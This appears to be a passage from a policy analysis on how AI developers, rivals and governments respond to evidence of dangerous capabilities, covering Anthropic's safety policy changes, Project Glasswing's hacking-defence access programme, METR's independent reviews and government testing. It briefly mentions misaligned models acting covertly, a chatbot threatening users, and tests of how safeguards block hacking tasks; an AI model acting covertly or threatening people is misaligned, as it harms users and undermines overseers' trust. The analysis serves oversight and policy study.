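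Karnofsky replies that a lone pause would probably have failed as a signal. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time in the grey zone, and thinks most people would see a pause during that time as a false alarm. Rivals would gain customers, investors and recruits, and Anthropic would lose influence, because a proposal that everyone stop is more believable when it comes from a company in the lead. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't think the leading developers are all waiting for an assurance that the others will slow down too.

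This argument is strongest for biological weapons, where even a large laboratory trial did not settle the question. It is weaker for hacking, where a company can point to working attacks. Karnofsky was writing in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back its largest training run. OpenAI's pauses show that a leading developer can slow down for a few weeks and explain why. They were too short and limited to show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

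Karnofsky thinks it might be right for a company to pause alone in some future circumstances. He objects to promising this in advance, because the right decision would depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing. A critic could answer that the promise is useful because, without it, the company might find reasons not to pause when the time came.

Some people asked why Anthropic did not keep its old promise until it was about to break it. Karnofsky answers that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that if Anthropic had dropped the promise at the last moment, other developers would have learned that safety commitments last only until they become inconvenient. Williams and Freund fear that other companies may draw a similar lesson from the early change and weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

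Their verdict on version 3 is mixed. They first disliked it, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They viewed it more favourably after considering the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and honoured it, it would have fallen behind its rivals. If it had kept the promise but planned to rely on an exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its models added. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

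They still think Anthropic could have promised more. It could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. They think whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond to it.

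## What outsiders must be shown before they act

A developer that wants rivals or governments to act on a test result must argue that the result justifies the action. That argument depends on several further claims, and a sceptic can accept the result and still reject any of them.

### From a test result to a demand

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model can do the task under test. | Results that other testers can reproduce | The test is easier than the real task, or the model saw the answers in training. |
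| 2. Real people could do harm with it. | Trials comparing people with and without the model, or records of real misuse | People would fail for lack of skill, materials or persistence, or someone would stop them. |
| 3. The model adds materially to the existing risk. | Comparisons with rival models and older tools | Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. |
| 4. The proposed safeguards would reduce the risk. | Attempts to break them, and records of how well they worked in use | Determined people would get round them, and everyone else would bear the cost. |
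| 5. Other developers will soon have the same ability. | Tests of rivals' models, and how long rivals took to catch up in the past | The leader may be far ahead, which leaves time to learn more. |
| 6. One developer acting alone is not enough. | Signs that attackers would switch to a model without safeguards | Rivals may add safeguards of their own accord. |
| 7. So others should act. | Estimates of what the action would cost them and how much harm it would prevent | Something cheaper, such as better defences, would work as well. |

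The whole argument is less certain than any one of these claims. Suppose an official thinks each of the first six is 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. That might justify a minor precaution, but few governments would stop a product launch on those odds.

Which claim the official doubts also matters. Suppose the official is 90 per cent sure of five claims but only 30 per cent sure that real people could do harm with the model. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9⁵ × 0.3, or 18 per cent. Raising the five strong claims to 99 per cent increases that chance to only 29 per cent, whereas raising the weak one to 90 per cent increases it to 53 per cent. A developer therefore gains little by publishing more exam scores if its audience already believes that the model is good at biology but doubts that novices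 could use it to do harm.

The faster rivals can match a model, the clearer it is that one developer's safeguards are not enough. However, it also becomes easier to argue that the model adds little to the risk. A developer can therefore make the strongest case for outside action when it is ahead but rivals are clearly about to catch up.

Once rivals have caught up, each company can truthfully say that its next release adds little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards across the industry could weaken over time if companies measure risk against competitors. Ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent would together raise it by 63 per cent. Officials can avoid this problem by asking how much risk all the models together add, compared with a world that has none of them.

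### Biology and hacking compared

The evidence for biological risk is stronger on what models can do than on whether they help the people using them. Models now outscore experts on virology questions, but the one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. Without evidence of such a benefit, a developer also cannot show that its model adds materially to the risk.

The case for a remedy in biology is stronger. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help with a biological weapon, filters have proved affordable, and several companies run them. However, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models over 11 months with the filters off (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Contractors are less worrying than the general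 public, but a rival told to adopt filters could fairly question how reliably Anthropic runs its own.

For hacking, the step from the model to real harm is much shorter, because the model can carry out most of an attack itself. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The main gap in the evidence is that testers have mostly watched models attack networks that nobody was defending. Sceptics also dispute how much the newest models add to the ability to find flaws, but they dispute the gain in exploiting flaws much less.

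The evidence on hacking shows convincingly that there is a danger, but not that restrictions are the best answer to it. Defenders and attackers often make the same requests, so a filter that stops attackers also hinders defenders. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That is the company's own count, but even a fraction of it would be a substantial benefit, and withholding the ability from everyone would have prevented it. In biology, by contrast, most people would accept restrictions if they believed in the danger.

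### Why officials and companies acted on hacking

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government issued Executive Order 14409. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the order selects models for early government review by their hacking ability. The order may focus on hacking because outsiders could verify the hacking findings, the harm was near, and defenders could do something about it.

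In March 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) called the response to advances like this one "underwhelming". The danger was of the same kind as in 2026, and defenders could have started patching then too. But Google had announced a result on its own tests, whereas Anthropic showed working attacks on software that people use every day. This suggests that verification mattered, although the later models were also far more capable, so the harm was nearer.

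Few outsiders could verify much in April 2026, because Anthropic was keeping most of the flaws secret until developers had fixed them. The people best able to check were those who maintained the affected software, since they received reports about their own code. A company that fixes its software also protects itself whatever anyone else does, so it can act without believing that safeguards on models work or that rivals will soon catch up. Much of the early response to the hacking evidence therefore shows that people will defend themselves once they see a threat, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept limits on their own models for the sake of others.

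In biology, outsiders have acted on a danger they could not verify. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 although nobody had demonstrated the danger. The safeguards were a small enough burden that the companies did not need a demonstration. The burden of acting probably explains outsiders' decisions as much as the quality of the evidence does.

Because there are only two dangers to compare and they differ in several ways, nobody can say which difference mattered most. A new laboratory trial that found a large benefit to novices would help show which one did. Outsiders could verify the result, but the harm would still seem remote, and ordinary people could do little to protect themselves. If governments acted anyway, that would suggest that verification mattered most.

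### Making a company's own evidence credible

A company that asks others to act is usually also the main source of the evidence. Anthropic first tried to address this with a report on its safeguards, published in May 2025. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any internal models it thinks pose significant extra risk.

A good report makes it easy for critics to identify specific errors. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its case about misaligned models (models that might act against their developer's intentions) into eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The same section lists reasons the assessment might be wrong and includes a review of it by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

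A clear argument can still rest on evidence that only the company has seen. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund concluded that until broader review arrives, the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report but did not.

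Anthropic has nevertheless invited reviews that its policy did not require, mostly from METR. Their results have been mixed, which is a good sign that METR was not simply endorsing its host:

- In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.
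- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.
- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

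In the last of these reviews, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the factor named in its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but an official who read only the public statement would have thought Anthropic was more clearly below the threshold than it was.

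METR then made its own assessment, with much closer access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

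Reviewers of this kind need to be both well informed and independent. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. A sceptic might add that METR helped to invent policies like Anthropic's and wants them to succeed. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and agreement among reviewers with different backgrounds would be more convincing than any one verdict.

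Reviews of a single company cannot show whether its rivals pose the same risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI systems that companies use internally, and draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR thinks the whole industry should adopt regular assessments like this. Such assessments could help a developer that wants others to act by providing evidence of what its competitors' models can do, which it cannot collect itself.

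Government test institutes can go further and repeat the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has no model to sell, so its results on Mythos Preview and Astra gave outsiders an independent reason to believe the developers. But the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. If developers can choose when a government replicates their results, outsiders will wonder about the models that developers withhold.

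A government can also damage its own credibility by working alone. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers.

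### What developers hold back

A developer has a commercial interest in what it tells the public about danger. Denying a risk can save it the cost of safeguards, while announcing one can advertise a powerful product or lead to rules that favor it over its rivals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, discusses the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who offer evidence that narrows the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who offer evidence that widens it. A developer that uses its own threshold to argue for a rule requiring its own safeguards is an issue advocate, even if it is sincere, so officials should get evidence on other policies from someone else.

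Redaction is harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

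METR's terms make this problem less serious. They allowed METR to state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that, by its own account, had several plausible interpretations.

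Some details of the evidence would be dangerous to publish. A report of a highly successful biology trial could serve as instructions for causing harm, and a working attack on unpatched software could be used until the software is patched. A developer can publish the software flaw once people have fixed it. A biological method stays dangerous, so the most persuasive evidence might never become public, and officials with security clearances may be the only outsiders who can see it.

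### How much proof to demand

Even if evidence were credible, people would still disagree about how much of it a government needs before it acts. That disagreement became prominent in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill aimed at severe harms from advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science".

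*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements about the evidence needed for AI policy, including the next three. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that there are no past data for calibrating a probability of disaster from AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risks. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani take a milder view, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal". Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work.

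Casper and colleagues reply that this standard favours inaction because companies decide what evidence to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later hold against them, so developers have a reason to avoid frank risk assessments unless the law requires them.

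A clean record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each flight carried the same risk, nine successes were consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of failure as high as 28 per cent per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/9)), so the record was weak evidence of safety. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the yearly risk is low.

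Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would give governments the full documents and the public a redacted version, which would partly solve the problem METR had at Anthropic.

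One objection is that process rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering evidence. Another objection is that the rules would burden developers. Casper and colleagues concede this, but say that the burden is generally far lighter than that of substantive rules, and that major developers have already promised to do the most demanding things, such as risk assessments. That is less reassuring for a small developer that has made no such promises. Despite their different slogans, both camps want a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Bommasani's group does not say what regulators should do to bring them about.

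Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry, and note that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. This is a reason to read such calls carefully, but a request for evidence is not wrong just because a company would benefit from delay. Some of the loudest warnings about AI also come from companies that sell it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a more useful lesson from the tobacco case, where suppressing independent research left consumers with less choice and weakened policy. It would count simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harm.

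Others would reverse the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US states, describes the precautionary principle, under which those who promote a technology must justify it. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. For biological weapons, nobody can currently show whether the risk from the best models is low or high, so regulators would have to keep the models off the market if they required proof of safety, and could not act if they required proof of danger.

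A sensible standard probably lies between these and varies with how easily a government or company could correct a mistake. In a personal post on METR's website, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer still controls the model, because the developer can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem. Nobody can do that for a model whose weights are public. The researcher also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since the work takes months.

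Delay does more harm when models improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking task a model can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold (2^(18/4.7)) in the 18 months that a law might take to pass and come into force.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is easiest to defend when the first harms are small. That may be true of hacking, since companies suffer minor attacks all the time and can learn from them. The danger from biological weapons is harder to prove, and waiting for proof could do more harm, because the first clear demonstration outside a laboratory could be an epidemic.

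## How other companies respond

When a developer finds that a model has a dangerous new ability, other companies can copy the developer's policy, copy one of its safeguards, restrict their own comparable models, or repair their own systems so that attackers gain less. A company can publish a policy while doubting that any current model is dangerous, and it will repair its own software out of self-interest. It has less reason to restrict a model it could sell, so a restriction is a better sign that it takes the danger seriously.

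### Copying the policy and the filters

Other companies quickly adopted policies like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven that have done so. Many had promised governments a policy at the Seoul summit. Most adopted theirs before any developer had announced that a model might have crossed a threshold for biological weapons, so such an announcement cannot have been their reason.

Companies can also follow each other in weakening safety commitments, as Williams and Freund feared they would after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. More encouragingly, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra that summer, six months after Anthropic's change.

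Companies are more likely to have been responding to evidence when they added filters for biological weapons content. Anthropic reports that some companies have adopted classifiers similar to the ones it switched on in May 2025. It is hard to tell how much of this was imitation. OpenAI's models were approaching its own biology threshold at about the same time, so OpenAI might have added safeguards anyway. Imitation would be clearer if a company had added classifiers while its models were still well below its own threshold.

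Anthropic may have influenced its rivals without changing their view of the danger, by showing that they too could run the filters at a reasonable cost. A company that already thought there was a small chance of disaster would then have more reason to add filters.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, drew the largest response from other companies so far. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that would use Mythos Preview for defensive work. They were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google was using a direct rival's model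 to check its own code, while OpenAI was not a named partner.

Anthropic covered up to $100 million of use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Project Glasswing aimed to give defenders a head start. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million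 people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

Anthropic later found ways to share the model's abilities without giving users direct access to it. It released to the general public Claude Fable 5, which blocks hacking work that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another approach, in which a security product runs the model in the background and gives the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit.

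In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) sets out who qualifies:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
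| Red Team | The above, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Testing safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Existing Glasswing members and a few others, vetted jointly with the US government |

The access tiers differ greatly in what the model will do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for the Defense tier. They blocked none for the Red Team tier, where the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. Safety at that tier therefore depends on choosing trustworthy users and monitoring them.

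### What the partners found and fixed

The partners found far more flaws than they could quickly repair. By 22 May, the roughly 50 original partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first update. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, Anthropic had counted 129,000 verified flaws in a survey of only some partners, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check either number, because most of the partners' findings are not public.

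Other companies can learn more about open-source software from Anthropic's public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
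| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take them nearly four years. The real backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic misses some patches and some of the reports are false alarms. Even so, Anthropic predicted a head start of a year at most. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

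Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these companies were fixing their own software, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Self-interest thus led to quick repairs where the software's owner had staff to spare, but it was much less effective for the shared code on which everyone relies.

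Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who has followed the project since April, thinks its results fall short of Anthropic's claims. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's detailed ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard showed 629. About 1,650 findings were duplicates, often because someone else had found the flaw while Anthropic's report was waiting.

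Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weaker evidence of hype than it may seem, because the project is supposed to fix flaws before attackers use them, and success would also produce a low number. To tell hype from success, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody reports in advance. The severity ratings are stronger evidence of hype, because they suggest that Anthropic's early totals overstated the number of serious flaws.

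In October, Anthropic (2026) announced further help for open-source projects and critical infrastructure, and wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### A private company choosing whom to protect

Glasswing gave one company control over who could use the best available tool for finding flaws. An article in ProMarket calls the partners "a private league of corporate titans" guarding civilisation from a risk of their own making. Several partners sell security products, so early access may also have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Hospitals and small software firms outside the group would face the same attackers without access to the tool.

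The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes the broader complaint that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and draws money and attention away from making computer systems more resilient. The patching figures support the second point, since open-source projects were short of people to fix even the flaws they knew about.

Anthropic responds that wider access would also have helped attackers. It said in May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If that was true, someone had to choose a limited group, and starting with software that billions of people use was a reasonable way to protect people without access. But this is a stronger argument for limiting access than for letting Anthropic decide who gets it. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands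 of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, about a thousand times the number it had given access.

An independent body could make these choices instead. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests turning Glasswing into a permanent organisation run by several companies. It compares this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every US nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident because a failure at one plant could discredit them all. Anthropic said at the launch that an independent third party might be the ideal home for such work. The October changes only partly moved in this direction, by letting more people apply and giving the US government a role in vetting the top tier.

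### What OpenAI and Google did with their own models

OpenAI began screening people who used its models for security work before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. Users who proved their identity with a government document faced fewer obstacles. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to be more permissive with security requests.

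OpenAI released its next general model, GPT-5.5, to the public about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement and offered a specialised version in limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in outside hacking tests, yet Anthropic kept its whole model from the public, while OpenAI relied on safeguards in the public version and restricted only the more permissive specialised version.

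In July, Google DeepMind (2026) followed by reserving Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, for governments and trusted partners. It argued, much as Anthropic had, that defenders needed a head start and that attackers could misuse the technology. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that Google published no selection criteria, price or date for a general release. In September, Flynn's (2026) *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* announced a larger limited-access scheme, the Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises checks to ensure that members use it only for defence and research.

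By the autumn, all three companies sold a general model to the public and kept a less restricted or more specialised one for approved defenders. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in September.

Anthropic's announcement probably encouraged OpenAI and Google to restrict their specialised cybersecurity models, but it can't have been the whole cause. OpenAI's programme came first, and each company could see the danger in its own tests. They were also competing for a market. Google presented Flash Cyber as a cheaper alternative to "large, costly cybersecurity models", a fair description of Mythos Preview. Both companies kept selling their general models, so they gave up little by restricting the specialised ones. Their response shows that rivals will adopt a restriction when they lose little by it, but not whether they would withhold a main product because of another company's evidence.

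### Clauses that refer to rivals

Some clauses in safety frameworks let a company use weaker safeguards if its rivals do, while others require it to use stronger ones if its rivals do.

| Policy | If a rival... | ...the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | is so reckless that a global catastrophe is imminent | might loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, second version | passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | might lower its safeguards, but would invest significantly in making the case for US government action |
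| Anthropic, version 3 | has more effective safeguards | will make a significant effort to match them, given strong evidence and comparable costs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | may adjust its safeguards, if it says so publicly, adds no meaningful risk and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | does not adopt similar measures | may not adopt all of its own |

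Anthropic's escape clause became much easier to use between the first and second versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version's clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". The second required only that a rival be "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in ordinary competition. The duty to press the US government was supposed to compensate for this, but it would have applied just as Anthropic was lowering its own safeguards, when officials would have had most reason to question its motives.

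Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's critical levels and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The word "aims" leaves the company room to decide otherwise. This provision concerns Google's own models, whereas Anthropic's clause would have had it campaign for government action because of what a rival was doing.

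Version 3 contains the only one of these clauses that can raise standards. Williams and Freund welcome it and encourage other companies to copy it, but it depends on knowing what rivals do. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra could test the clause, because OpenAI has published a description of the monitoring system and its cost. An outsider could ask Anthropic whether it thinks OpenAI's system is more effective than its own and, if so, when it will match it. If companies kept such details secret, a rival could always answer that it lacked strong evidence.

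### How comparison with rivals can lower standards

Measuring a model's risk against rivals' models can weaken safeguards across an industry even if no company makes a large change. Suppose three developers each let their filters miss up to 20 per cent more dangerous requests than the leakiest rival's filters do. Developer A starts by missing 10 requests in every thousand. B then allows itself 12 and C allows itself about 14. When A next revises its policy, it compares itself with C and settles on 17. After each developer has set its standard three times, the leakiest filter misses

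10 × 1.2⁸ ≈ 43 requests per thousand,

more than four times as many as at the start. (The numbers are invented.) Attackers will look for the leakiest model, so they benefit from every step.

A fixed limit would prevent this. If all three had agreed never to miss more than 12 requests, the decline would have stopped at B. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival also helps, because a company under that rule can weaken its safeguards only if they remain stronger than its rival's. Its safeguards could still fall close to those of the least careful company in the market.

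One serious argument for comparing risks anyway is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict safeguards on one more model inconvenience its users and protect hardly anyone. Anthropic also argues that a careful company that holds back alone will fall behind less careful ones, losing its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit" and its influence over how others behave. This is the main reason it gave for making its more demanding safeguards depend on what the rest of the industry does.

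Every developer can use this defence, which weakens it. If each believes that its rivals are less careful, each has a reason to keep going, including those that are wrong. The defence is also a stronger argument against stopping development than against limiting a release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months, but it kept building models and had a successor, Mythos 5, in use by August. It lost some sales by restricting access but did not clearly lose its place among the leading developers.

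### Sharing findings and publishing weights

Developers can warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats from misuse and worrying new abilities. This lets a company that discovers a jailbreak warn others whose models might have the same weakness. But participation is voluntary, and because the exchanges are largely confidential, outsiders cannot judge how much members share or whether it changes what they do. Competition law also makes companies cautious about what they discuss, especially any plan to slow development together.

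A company gets better evidence about a rival's model by testing it than by reading about it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic went further with Glasswing, giving Google and Microsoft an unreleased model to use on their own software. Both companies could check whether the flaws it found were real, so they had to rely much less on Anthropic's word.

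Developers that publish their models' weights have to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous, because once anyone can download it, they can no longer filter requests, check users' identities or withdraw access. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version did not reach its High level, and that the release would add little to what other open models could already do. Under its framework of the same year, Meta instead keeps a high-risk model inside the company until safeguards have reduced the risk.

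Many developers of open models publish no comparable tests, and the release of one such model could undo much of what other companies achieve by restricting theirs. Glasswing's members would still benefit from the flaws they had patched, since attackers cannot exploit a patched flaw whatever model they use. Filters for biological weapons do not give this lasting protection, because a person refused by one company's filter can turn to a capable model that has none.

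## How governments respond with warnings, access requests and testing

Governments reacted to Mythos Preview much as companies did, starting with steps that protected their own institutions and required little of developers. US officials warned the largest banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Over the next two months, governments asked for access to the model and arranged to test other models. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary review process for new models.

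### Warnings to the banks

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major US banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators class all the invited banks as important to the stability of the financial system. The meeting was called at short notice, but many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

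The Federal Reserve declined to comment. But on 10 April Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision to hold it back as its own. Both accounts may be true, since the company says it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials before the announcement.

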